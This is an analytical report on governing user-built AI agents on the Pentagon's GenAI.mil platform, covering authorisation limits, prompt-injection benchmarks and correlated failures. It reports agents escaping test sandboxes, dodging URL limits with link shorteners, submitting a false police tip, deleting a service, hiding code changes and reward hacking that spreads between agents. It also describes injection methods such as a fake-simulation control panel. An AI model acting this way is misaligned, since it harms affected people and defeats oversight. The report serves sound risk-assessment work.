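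On 10 March 2026, Google added Agent Designer. Users describe a task in ordinary language, and the tool guides them through the details and builds the agent, so they don't need to program. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* says that the agents can perform multi-step tasks, take in various data sources and "be shared with teams for immediate deployment". The notice mentions no review between building an agent and sharing it.

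In most of the uses that officials and Google have described, agents produce documents. They draft after-action reports, turn sensitive images into memos, prepare papers for meetings, collect action items from calls and break large projects into checklists. Some agents analyse financial data. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* reports that people are supposed to review such drafts before submitting them.

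It is less clear what the agents can do to other systems. In January the Marine Corps listed connections to other enterprise systems as a future feature of the platform but gave no date, and none of the launch examples shows an agent changing a record in another system. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a more ambitious agent in the department, built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, that cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. The task force that built it works on GenAI.mil and at least two other platforms, but its leader did not say which one hosts this agent.

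The platform keeps growing. In June, the department's Chief Digital and AI Office announced that it was moving a search service with more than 50,000 defence policy documents to GenAI.mil. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the two new models arrived on 31 August. According to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*, the military version of ChatGPT lets users make custom GPTs, which are saved versions of the chatbot with their own instructions, and Grok offers reusable "playbooks". Staff can now build something like an agent in more than one way, so a count of those made with Agent Designer may miss those made with other tools.

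### Counting agents and users

By mid-April, less than five weeks after the launch, staff had built more than 103,000 agents and used them in more than 1.1 million sessions, an official told Breaking Defense. A session is one use of one agent by one person. Agents had run about 11 times on average, but a popular agent can account for thousands of sessions a week while others run once. The official put use at that point at about 180,000 sessions a week, while the total implies an average of more than 220,000 a week since the launch. Use had therefore probably fallen from an early peak, as it would if many people had built an agent just to try the tool.

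DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* reports that Jacob Glassman, a senior official, said in April that staff had created 100,000 agents in two weeks. He seems to have counted from when the Chief Digital and AI Office began releasing agents, which may explain the difference.

Later counts are harder to reconcile. On 23 June, CDAO (2026), as the Chief Digital and AI Office then styled itself, wrote that staff had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of agents. One week afterwards its head, Cameron Stanley, spoke of "more than 100,000", as Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reported. Stanley may have been repeating the April figure, or the office may have included agents that their builders had since deleted. Neither gave a definition. (The department renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO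 the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).)

The user counts also conflict. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) describes the 1.5 million people counted in mid-June as daily users. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) treats the same figure as everyone in the department who uses commercial AI tools, about 43% of its staff. Rogelberg's reading is more likely, because the department's other totals from the summer count everyone who has ever used the site. That total was a little over 1.7 million at the end of August, but *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a much higher weekly figure on 24 September. Both can be true only if at least a quarter of a million new users joined in just over three weeks and nearly all the earlier users returned in the same week, or if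 even more new users made up for those who didn't return. The new models may have attracted that many people, but a change in the counting method seems at least as likely.

Uncertainty about the number of agents matters more for governance than uncertainty about users. The office's public statements leave it unclear whether it has 100,000 agents or several times as many. It may keep an exact register internally, but its statements do not mention one.

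### What the authorisation covers, and what officials have said about it

Breaking Defense reports that the agents have an ATO at Impact Level 5 (IL5). The department's cloud levels 4 and 5 both allow controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified. Carroll explains that level 5 applies when the system is also a national security system, and that its requirements are stricter and more expensive. The level therefore determines which information staff may put into a tool, but not which actions the tool may take with that information.

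"The agents have an ATO" most likely means that an official authorised the service and that agents run under that decision for as long as they stay within its limits. Staff were building around 3,000 agents a day, so an official cannot have examined each one. The official who spoke to Breaking Defense also suggested this reading, saying that the authorisation rests on a framework with "clear operational boundaries" and that the department was extending proven security and governance models to AI. On this account, IL5 shows that the service meets rigorous controls for handling the department's information.

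Other officials have defended the arrangement on different grounds. Robert Malpass, a deputy chief in the Chief Digital and AI Office, praised a test and evaluation team that works on the safety and reliability of AI workflows. Andrew Mapes, then the office's acting second-in-command, argued that the military is in a race and cannot take five to ten years to adopt something new. Glassman told DefenseScoop's audience that the department had lost good people to resignations while the conflict with Iran added to the workload. One short-staffed team used GenAI.mil to write a report for Congress and said it was the best report the team had produced in five years.

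The pressure on staff is real, and these arguments support making the tool available, but they provide little evidence about whether the agents are safe. The testing that Malpass praised would be relevant, but Malpass gave no results. On quality, Glassman did not identify the report and doubted that "cold, hard metrics" would ever capture the gains. The department did not reply when Rogelberg asked about its efficiency claims.

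Google and the Chief Digital and AI Office hold regular training sessions and office hours. The clearest rules are in the U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), an order from January. It points marines to self-help material, makes users accountable for anything they produce with the platform and requires them to verify its output before official use. It permits controlled unclassified information but forbids personal, health and classified information.

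The ban on personal information is hard to follow in practice. Kelly, of Google, suggests using agents to draft award submissions for employees. Platform One's guide to its certificates, citing a Pentagon privacy regulation, counts a person's rank and age as personal information. A marine who followed the suggestion would have to either break the rule or leave out most of what identifies the nominee.

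Under the same order, a Marine Corps command needs approval from the deputy commandant for information to develop, buy or field a separate generative AI tool. An agent on GenAI.mil is hardly a separate tool in that sense, so even a corporal would apparently not need that approval to build one and share it with the battalion. But the Marine Corps wrote the order seven weeks before Agent Designer arrived and may have issued other rules since.

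The department's launch notice, its June announcement and its official's remarks to Breaking Defense describe the agents without stating who signed the authorisation, what its conditions are, where the boundary lies or which kinds of change would trigger a new review. They also do not specify which systems an agent can reach, whether it acts with the permissions of its builder or of the person running it, or whether anyone checks an agent before a whole team uses it. The authorising official may know all of this. Carroll notes that the military guards ATO packages so closely that other programmes are sometimes unaware that a reusable one exists. These omissions are therefore weak evidence that the work was not done, but they prevent outsiders from checking the claim of "clear operational boundaries".

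### Four test cases

US law defines an information system broadly, as a distinct set of resources organised to collect, process, use or share information. NIST defines a component as an identifiable building block of a system, and configuration settings as the adjustable parameters that affect what a component does or how secure it is. Its definition of a user covers both a person and a process acting on a person's behalf. The label matters because a system needs an ATO, while a component goes into an existing system's inventory and its assessor's tests. Staff manage a configuration through rules on who may change which settings, and a user needs an account with suitable permissions.

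| Object | Usual builder | Examination before use | Closest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet macro | Any office worker | Usually none | A user's file, which configuration settings can restrict |
| Low-code application | Staff with little programming | Depends on how the agency classifies it | Component or system, according to its purpose |
| Container on Platform One | A software team | Scans, a tester and a signed certificate | System with inherited controls |
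| User-built agent on GenAI.mil | Any user of the site | None mentioned at launch | Configuration when built, closer to a user when it acts |

A macro is a list of commands saved inside a spreadsheet. The agency approves the spreadsheet program as a component and can set it to run macros only from trusted folders. The macro repeats the same steps each time, with the permissions of whoever opened the file. Nobody writes a security plan for it, which is fine while it only adds up a column. But if a benefits office used a macro to calculate every payment, it would be doing the work of a system without having been approved as one.

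Low-code tools let staff assemble an application from ready-made forms, tables and rules. One such platform, Appian's government cloud, is listed on DoD Cyber Exchange, the department's cybersecurity website, with a provisional authorisation at IL5. That authorisation covers the company's service. A form for booking meeting rooms could reasonably count as a component of an office system that already has an ATO. An application that stores medical certificates and decides claims has its own information, users and mission, so under Carroll's rule it would get its own ATO, with most of the controls inherited.

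Platform One gives the container a boundary diagram, impact ratings and a certificate. Under RAISE, however, the Navy could bring the same container into a platform's existing ATO as a component. Whether the container is labelled a system or a component therefore depends on the agency's choice rather than the technology, and in both programmes that choice changes little about how the container is tested.

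The agent fits none of the labels well. When first built, it is mostly configuration (instructions, a selection of data sources and perhaps some tools) running on a model and a service that an official has already authorised. Once it starts work it resembles a user, because it reads, decides and acts for somebody, and an account with narrow permissions may then restrain it better than a security plan would. When a unit shares the agent and comes to depend on it, the agent also begins to meet the legal definition of a system. The same can happen with a macro, but a macro only runs its set commands, whereas an agent chooses its next step after reading whatever someone has given it.

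Platform One's rules suggest distinguishing agents by what they connect to. An agent that drafts a report from files its user has just supplied adds no connection and can count as a configuration. Standing access to a claims database or a mailbox is a new external connection, for which Platform One would normally require a new certificate, even from an experienced team whose code had passed every scan. The department's statements about GenAI.mil are consistent with treating all its agents as configurations, whatever they connect to. Under that approach, the platform's own approval has to set all the limits on what each agent can do.

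## Whether a platform's authorisation limits the risk of a single agent

If a platform's approval has to set all the limits on its agents, it matters which limits an approval can set. A paper from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, claims that authorising a platform does not limit the risk of each agent on it. By the paper's own account, its authors had AI assistance and the Alliance has not officially reviewed it, so the claim needs support from elsewhere. The case for it has four premises:

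1. By signing an authorisation, an official accepts the risk of a system as the assessor examined it.
2. An agent's risk depends on its instructions, the data it reads, the tools it can use and how heavily people rely on it. Users settle all of these after the official has signed.
3. An agent can do harm while every one of the platform's controls works.
4. An authorisation restrains an agent only where the platform enforces a limit.

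If all four hold, a platform's authorisation limits what an agent can read, change, send or start, but not how it acts within those limits. This conclusion is narrower than the Alliance's claim and easier to defend.

### What the official accepted

A defender of the current process could answer that the RMF already accounts for purpose. NIST tells the authorising official to weigh the mission, and under Carroll's rule the same software needs a new ATO for a new mission. An official who authorises a platform for building agents should therefore have considered what staff will build with it.

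An official could accept the risk of agents that do not exist yet if the authorisation package describes a narrow enough range of uses. An official who authorises an email system similarly accepts the risk of messages nobody has written, because it is clear in advance what an email can do. "Drafting documents from unclassified files, for a person to check" is narrow enough. An assessor could build the most troublesome agent that fits the description, attack it and report the result. "Automating staff work" is too broad, since it covers both an agent that tidies up minutes and one that pays invoices.

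It is harder to notice when an agent leaves the range. People consider the RMF's question about mission when they prepare or review an authorisation package, and a caseworker who connects an agent to a mailbox does neither. Sometimes the software changes and the user does nothing new. MeriTalk reported that Brandon Dixon, co-founder of the security company Ent, described a hospitality company whose human resources staff uploaded sensitive records through WhatsApp after the app had added Meta's AI. The company had approved WhatsApp but not the AI feature. This is a single anecdote from someone whose firm sells security software, but the mistake is easy to imagine in any office.

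An official can therefore accept an agent's risk before anyone builds the agent, but only if the package states the limits of what such agents can do and something enforces those limits.

### Two agents on one platform

Suppose the benefits office builds two agents on the same approved platform. They share a model, a login service, encryption and a log. One drafts replies to claimants' letters, and the other replies to claimants directly and updates their records.

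| | Drafting agent | Acting agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Letters that a caseworker uploads | Everything that arrives in the office's mailbox |
| What it can change | Nothing outside its own draft | Claim records, including bank details |
| What it can send | Nothing | Email to anyone |
| Who checks before anything happens | The caseworker who sends the reply | Nobody, unless the office adds an approval step |
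| Result of a successful prompt injection | A misleading draft | A payment to the wrong account and a reassuring email to the claimant |
| Repair | Delete the draft | Recover the money, if the bank still can |

Gleb Tsipursky, a consultant who helps organisations adopt AI, makes the same distinction in a FedScoop opinion piece, *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*. He puts a system that summarises a memo or drafts an email in one risk category, and an agent that sends messages outside the agency, changes records or starts transactions in another.

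The tools account for most of the difference, but the other choices matter too. The drafting agent reads letters from strangers, so an attacker can reach it by sending one. If the caseworker used it only on internal policy documents, an attacker would first need to get into the office's files. Reliance can also grow without anyone changing the agent. A caseworker who tries it on five letters a week will probably read each draft closely, but an office that has cut staff because the drafts are good may not.

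### How often attackers can hijack an agent

The chance of a successful prompt injection also depends on how people set up and use an agent. Some of the best-known figures come from *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) first published in January 2025. The testers ran agents on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released three months earlier, using AgentDojo, a set of simulated settings with tools for office work, travel, messaging and banking. In each test, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries out a different instruction planted in the material it reads.

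The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the office tasks and testing them on others. The best of these worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in the three settings they were not designed for. In a further test with five harmful tasks, the average success rate was 57% on a single try and 80% when the testers made 25 attempts.

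That model is long out of date, and its figures don't indicate how today's agents would perform. The size of the jump still matters to an authorising official, because the same agent looked fairly safe or very vulnerable depending on how hard the attackers had tried. An assessor who ran only a standard set of known attacks could report a low figure in good faith.

Later models resist prompt injection better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, including the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 families. Each attacker controlled one item that the agent would read, such as an email or a code comment. In most scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and hide it from the user. About 3% of attempts succeeded. Every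 model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The attackers could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. A real attacker would seldom know so much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. They add that even a low rate matters for agents that read thousands of outside items a day. The figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro is a poor guide to later versions, though it may look alarming because GenAI.mil started with Gemini. When the researchers replayed a collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

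Tests of a single model in different settings give clearer evidence that the choice of model does not by itself determine an agent's risk. Anthropic published such figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and VentureBeat reported them. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When the agent worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the success rate had reached 78.6%. Extra safeguards reduced that last figure to 57.1%. An official who had seen only the coding result would not have known about the risk to the agent using the graphical interface.

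More recent results are also mixed. According to The Decoder, Anthropic recorded no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on a broader test from the security firm Gray Swan. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, reports a much higher average across a wide mix of models, some of them old. An AI judge found that 19.6% of attacks had compromised the agent, while an automatic check found 15.4%. Newer or more capable models were not always safer. By the AI judge's count, 26.3% of attacks compromised GPT-5, compared with 12.6% for GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano. Success rates also varied widely between tasks.

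These tests differ too much in their attackers, models and counting methods to show a trend. In all of them, though, the rate at which attacks succeed depends on the whole setup, including the agent's tools, the material it reads and the number of tries an attacker gets. An official who authorises a platform may know which model it runs, but users choose much of the rest of the setup.

A hijacking rate also doesn't measure how much damage each success does. CAISI's five tasks ranged from emailing a stranger a harmless message to a ransom attack, in which the agent sent away the user's five largest files, deleted the originals and demanded money for their return. Some attacks worked far more often than average and others far less. CAISI warned that even a low success rate for stealing data should be taken seriously, because one success could do so much damage.

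### Macros, caseworkers and agents

Office software has always let people do things that no official has examined. A faulty macro can corrupt a payments spreadsheet, and a dishonest caseworker with a valid account can approve a fraudulent claim. These risks don't lead anyone to call the document store's ATO worthless, so holding agents to a different standard may seem unfair.

The comparison is largely right. An ATO has never limited what staff do with their permissions, and agencies do not expect it to. Instead, they vet caseworkers, train them, start them on simple claims and dismiss them for dishonesty. Nobody can discipline a macro, but it repeats the same steps each time, so its author can test it on last month's figures and have some confidence in it this month.

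Neither approach transfers easily to an agent. Its behaviour changes with what it reads, so a month of good work is weaker evidence than it would be for a macro. It can also fall for tricks that would rarely work on a person. A caseworker who found a line of tiny print saying "approve this claim" would probably report the claimant. In the hijacking competition, attackers told agents they were inside a simulation and gave them a fake control panel. With small wording changes, this template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

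The ATO is no weaker than it was before agents arrived, but agencies also relied on recruitment, supervision and discipline to govern what people did with their access, and an agent that someone has just built has not gone through any of these. The Marine Corps' rule that users are responsible for whatever they produce with GenAI.mil is a partial substitute. It suits the drafting agent because the user sees the reply before the claimant does.

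### Harm without a failed control

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a police page about the murder, with a form for the public. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, but Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the page described no suspect.

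The model sent the tip through a form that the police provide for the public. The police found no sign of unauthorised access to their systems, and Anthropic's account mentions no attacker. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reported that the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators, but Anthropic did not discover it for ten weeks.

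An assessor could have tested the login, encryption and logging on both sides and found nothing wrong, because the fault was a missing instruction. On a platform like GenAI.mil, the user who builds an agent writes its instructions.

The false tip is one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), some of which involved websites of federal, state and local agencies. In another, an unreleased research model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task, and describes the real-world impact as minimal. Some cases did involve a failed control, such as when Claude Mythos Preview ran commands on a university's server through a flaw in the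 server's software. Incidents that a developer finds in its own records can show that agents behave this way, but not how often.

An outage at Amazon is harder to classify. Breaking Defense, citing the Financial Times, reports that an Amazon agent called Kiro chose to upgrade a software service by deleting it and starting over, that it did so without asking anyone, and that the outage lasted 13 hours. Breaking Defense does not give Amazon's side of the story, so it is unclear whether Kiro had more access than its job required. Somebody may have set a control wrongly, or the job may have required permission to delete, in which case the control worked as intended but did not prevent the outage.

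NIST recognises that an agent can cause trouble without an attacker. Its request for information in the Federal Register (2026) included models that pursue misaligned objectives or engage in specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose. Anthropic has since published case studies of agents altering records and hiding a code change. If an agent has permission to edit a record, access controls do not distinguish an improper change from legitimate work.

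An agent that only reads can also create a security problem. Garrett Lee, a sales executive in Broadcom's security business, gave MeriTalk's audience a hypothetical example. An organisation gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness reports and deployment plans, all properly protected. Someone then asks which units are likely to have readiness problems over the next 60 days. The answer is in effect an assessment of the force's weak points, which none of the documents contained.

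Lee's company sells security products, and he described no real incident, but his reasoning is sound. Staff set permissions on files and records, but they cannot set one in advance for a conclusion the agent has yet to draw. An analyst with the same access could always have combined the sources by hand, but an agent can do it in response to one question, and the person asking may not realise how sensitive the answer is. IL5 does not solve this, because it covers unclassified information and the combined assessment might deserve classification. If the user shares the answer with a team, it may reach people who could not have opened all the sources.

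### What a human reviewer can catch

People are supposed to check what agents on GenAI.mil write before submitting it. This is a strong safeguard for an agent that only drafts, because the draft has no effect until somebody uses it, and a caseworker with the claimant's letter open can see if the reply gives the wrong date.

Reviewers are less likely to notice what a draft leaves out. In one of the competition's scenarios, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and omit it from the summary. The user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline. A read-only agent could still have left the message out of the summary, although it could not have marked it as read.

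In about half the cases where attackers got Gemini 2.5 Pro to take the harmful action, its final answer also hid the attack and met any other tests the judges applied. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share was about a quarter. Many agents keep a history of their tool calls that would expose the manipulation, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively.

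Review of an agent's actions comes too late unless something makes the agent wait, and an instruction to wait may not be enough. In another of Anthropic's cases, testers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before submitting a form. It submitted the form several times by mistake because it expected one more confirmation page. If the benefits office wants a person to approve each email, the mail system should hold the message until that person releases it, so that the safeguard doesn't depend on the agent understanding when to stop.

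### How far enforced permissions go

Enforced permissions limit the worst case, which is the main protection a platform's authorisation can give. If the drafting agent has no way to send email, no hidden instruction can make it send one, however easy the model is to hijack. An attacker who succeeded 81% of the time against the drafting agent would get many misleading drafts, while one who succeeded 0.5% of the time against the acting agent could get money.

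An official can decide whether to accept the risk of agents whose behaviour nobody can predict. The official assumes that every agent will at some point do the worst thing its permissions allow, and asks whether the agency could tolerate that. For agents that only draft from uploaded files, the answer will often be yes.

This approach works only if the limits actually constrain the agent. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated test environment and had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet from a test environment. In another OpenAI case, an outside laboratory mistakenly gave a model live internet access, according to Digital Trends. The UK's AI Security Institute separately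 recorded 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet across 122 test runs of the two companies' models.

The OpenAI and Anthropic intrusions happened during tests of hacking ability, and Anthropic ran its own tests without its usual monitoring and misuse filters, so the incidents are poor evidence of what an office agent would do. They are better evidence about boundaries, because OpenAI thought its test environment was isolated and the outside laboratory did not mean to connect a model to the internet. An authorisation package can contain the same kind of error, and an assessor who reads the boundary diagram without trying to cross the boundary may miss it.

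Agents can also get around weak limits without hacking. Anthropic restricts the length of the web addresses that some of its tools will fetch, partly to block injection attacks. Several of its models avoided the restriction by using free link-shortening services.

How often an agent tries to get past a limit depends heavily on the model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment for running software), with more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1%. Security Affairs' *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* reports that when Anthropic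 recreated scenarios from its earlier incidents, newer models cut the rate of severely harmful actions from 82% to 31–33%.

This is rapid progress, and it would make agents safer on any platform. But the improvement comes from the model, so an agent's conduct can change for better or worse while the platform's controls stay the same. The test results may also make the newest model look better than it is. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, a version of the same model with stricter safeguards, expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. The company says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

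Even a limit that works may be too loose for a particular agent, because a shared platform has to allow whatever its most demanding agent needs. If one agent in the benefits office needs to edit claims and the platform sets permissions for all agents together, the drafting agent can edit claims too. Unless someone narrows the permissions for each agent, a simple agent could then do as much harm as the most powerful one.

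Permissions also cannot prevent misuse of a function that the agent needs for its work. The acting agent has to change bank details because claimants change banks, but the same permission lets it enter a thief's account number. The office could require a second person to approve each change, or have the agent's software check the account holder's name with the bank. These controls depend on what this agent does for this office, so the application's owner is responsible for them and cannot inherit them from the platform.

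How much of this applies to GenAI.mil depends on what its agents can access, which the Department of Defense has not made public. If they can only read what users give them and write text, the platform's authorisation limits the most serious harm they could do. Staff would still have to watch for poor drafts, missing information and combinations of data that reveal too much. If users can connect agents to mailboxes or official records, someone has to judge separately whether each connected agent should be able to act on what it finds there.

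## How risk adds up across many agents

An official could examine 100,000 connected agents separately, find each one acceptable and still accept far more harm than intended, because separate reviews do not assess combined risk. With that many agents, failures that are rare for any one of them happen regularly. A common cause, such as a fault in a shared model, can make many agents fail together. Agents that read one another's work can also pass failures on. These effects need different remedies, so they are worth working out separately.

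### Volume

In April, staff ran about 180,000 agent sessions a week on GenAI.mil. Suppose that one session in 100,000 ends in a harmful action, such as sending a file to the wrong person. This rate is illustrative, not measured on GenAI.mil or any other platform. It gives an average of 1.8 harmful actions a week, or about 94 a year. If sessions fail independently, the chance of at least one harmful action in a given week is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^180,000, or about 83%.

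| Assumed rate of harmful actions | Expected per week | Expected per year | Chance of at least one in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 sessions | 18 | 936 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 sessions | 1.8 | 94 | 83% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 sessions | 0.18 | 9 | 16% |

Few of the people who build the agents would see their own agent take a harmful action, because the 103,000 agents ran fewer than twice a week on average. At the middle rate, the owner of an average agent could expect to wait about 1,100 years for one. Nearly every owner could honestly report a clean record while the department dealt with almost two incidents a week.

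Testing cannot easily establish the true rate either. An assessor would have to run about 300,000 representative sessions without a failure, more than the whole platform handled in a week, to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000.

The April volume is probably out of date. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google, reports more than half a million custom agents. Two million people reportedly used the site in one September week. If each had run one agent once, the assumed rate would give 20 harmful actions that week. No single agent would have become riskier, and the growth alone would not necessarily have prompted the authorising official to make a new decision.

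A large total is not necessarily a reason to stop. Caseworkers also send files to the wrong people, and if they misdirect one file in 10,000, agents that misdirect one in 100,000 would reduce the harm. This only holds if the agents replace work that people were already doing. If they create new work, their failures add to the existing ones.

### A fault that many agents share

A much more dangerous platform can have the same average. Suppose that a fault in the shared model appears once in 1,000 weeks and makes 1% of that week's sessions do something harmful. Nothing goes wrong in the other 999 weeks. The bad week brings 1,800 failures, which averages 1.8 a week over the 1,000 weeks.

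| | Independent failures | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average per week | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Chance of at least one in a given week | 83% | 0.1% |
| Chance of a whole year with none | Practically zero | 95% |
| Ten or more in one week | About once in 1,000 years | About once in 19 years |
| Standard deviation of the weekly count | 1.3 | 57 |

The average hides the difference because it spreads one disaster over hundreds of weeks without failures. An official who signed a three-year authorisation for the platform with the shared fault would have an 86% chance of seeing no failures in that time, and the monitoring reports would look better than those from the platform with independent failures. A benefits office could routinely correct two wrong payments a week, but 1,800 at once would overwhelm the staff who correct them, and many claimants would miss their rent while they waited.

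Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula that explains why adding more agents doesn't smooth this out. If N agents make errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ, the variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The term divided by N shrinks as the number of agents grows, but ρσ² stays the same, so even a very small correlation can cause trouble. In the shared-fault example, the correlation between two sessions in the same week is only about 0.01. An assessor who compared a few hundred sessions would probably miss it, yet across 180,000 sessions it alone raises the standard deviation from 1.3 to 57.

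Engineers knew about shared errors long before language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs for the same task would fail independently. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a task. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus later repeated the experiment with 48 programs that coding agents had written using 23 models, and also found substantial overlap in their failures.

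Language models also tend to give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on exam questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. Two closely related Llama models agreed on 97% of the questions they both got wrong, which is probably the best guide to agents that run on the same model.

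Having several models check one another does not always catch such errors. On the benchmark in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong answer and outvote those that were right.

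These are mostly multiple-choice tests, which may exaggerate the problem. A tempting wrong option leads many models to make the same mistake, whereas an agent with tools can go wrong in many different ways. The agents' instructions and data also differ, so a fault in their model might affect only some of them. The 1% in the example is a guess that allows for this.

The addition of ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil should limit the damage from a fault in one company's model, although agents built with Google's Agent Designer may still share a model family. It is less clear how much a second provider protects against mistakes that all models tend to make. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors. Ross and colleagues found no significant effect of the provider, but their 21 pairs of models were too few to rule out a modest effect.

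In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) offer a way to choose models by how much they differ. They used a file-compression program to measure how much structure the writing of 38 models shared, then compared the models' mistakes on ten benchmarks. After a correction for chance, the most distinct pairs shared about half as many errors as the most similar pairs, though even the distinct pairs failed together more often than chance would predict.

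The common cause may also be something the agents read. Ross and colleagues simulated a market with AI traders and traders who bought and sold at random. With accurate information, prices followed the asset's true value more closely as the share of AI traders grew. The researchers then gave every AI trader the same commentary, which falsely claimed that the fair-value signal was too high. In a market of only AI traders, the average pricing error was then five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Something similar could happen on an office platform if someone added a wrong payment rule to a policy library that many agents consulted.

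Insurers use the term accumulation risk for the chance that a single event causes many losses at once. An insurer may be willing to cover any one house in a valley but refuse to cover them all, because one flood could damage every house. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) applies the idea to companies that depend on a few model providers. It notes that a provider usually runs several families of models that fail in different ways, which reduces the exposure somewhat.

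Sharing a model also has an advantage, because one repair can reach every agent, so acting quickly can prevent many failures. If the 1,800 failures were spread evenly through the week and staff suspended the affected agents after one day, about 260 would occur. An emergency stop does much less for independent failures, which have no single source to switch off.

### Failures that pass from one agent to another

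How often one agent's output becomes another's input is a better measure of risk than the number of possible pairs of agents. The 103,000 agents form about 5.3 billion possible pairs (103,000 × 102,999 ÷ 2), but almost none of these pairs interact. For example, an agent that drafts award citations on one base does not interact with an agent that sorts budget lines on another.

When agents do read each other's work, bad behaviour can spread quickly. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. Agents were told not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent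 counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had written in the previous round, with no label showing whether the system had accepted it. One planted agent cheated in every round. In the first round after it began cheating, 11% of agents cheated, and this rose to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

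The 44% and 2% come from agents that happened to have different neighbours, so something else may explain part of the gap. For instance, agents also cheated more after seeing honest colleagues fail the test. The smaller experiments are more convincing because Vaid changed only what the shared record showed. The networks also provided some reassurance, because when their agents moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 cheated.

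An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents that saw it also cheated. A platform that blocks a bad output should therefore also keep other agents from seeing it, although Vaid has not yet tested whether removing rejected code stops the spread.

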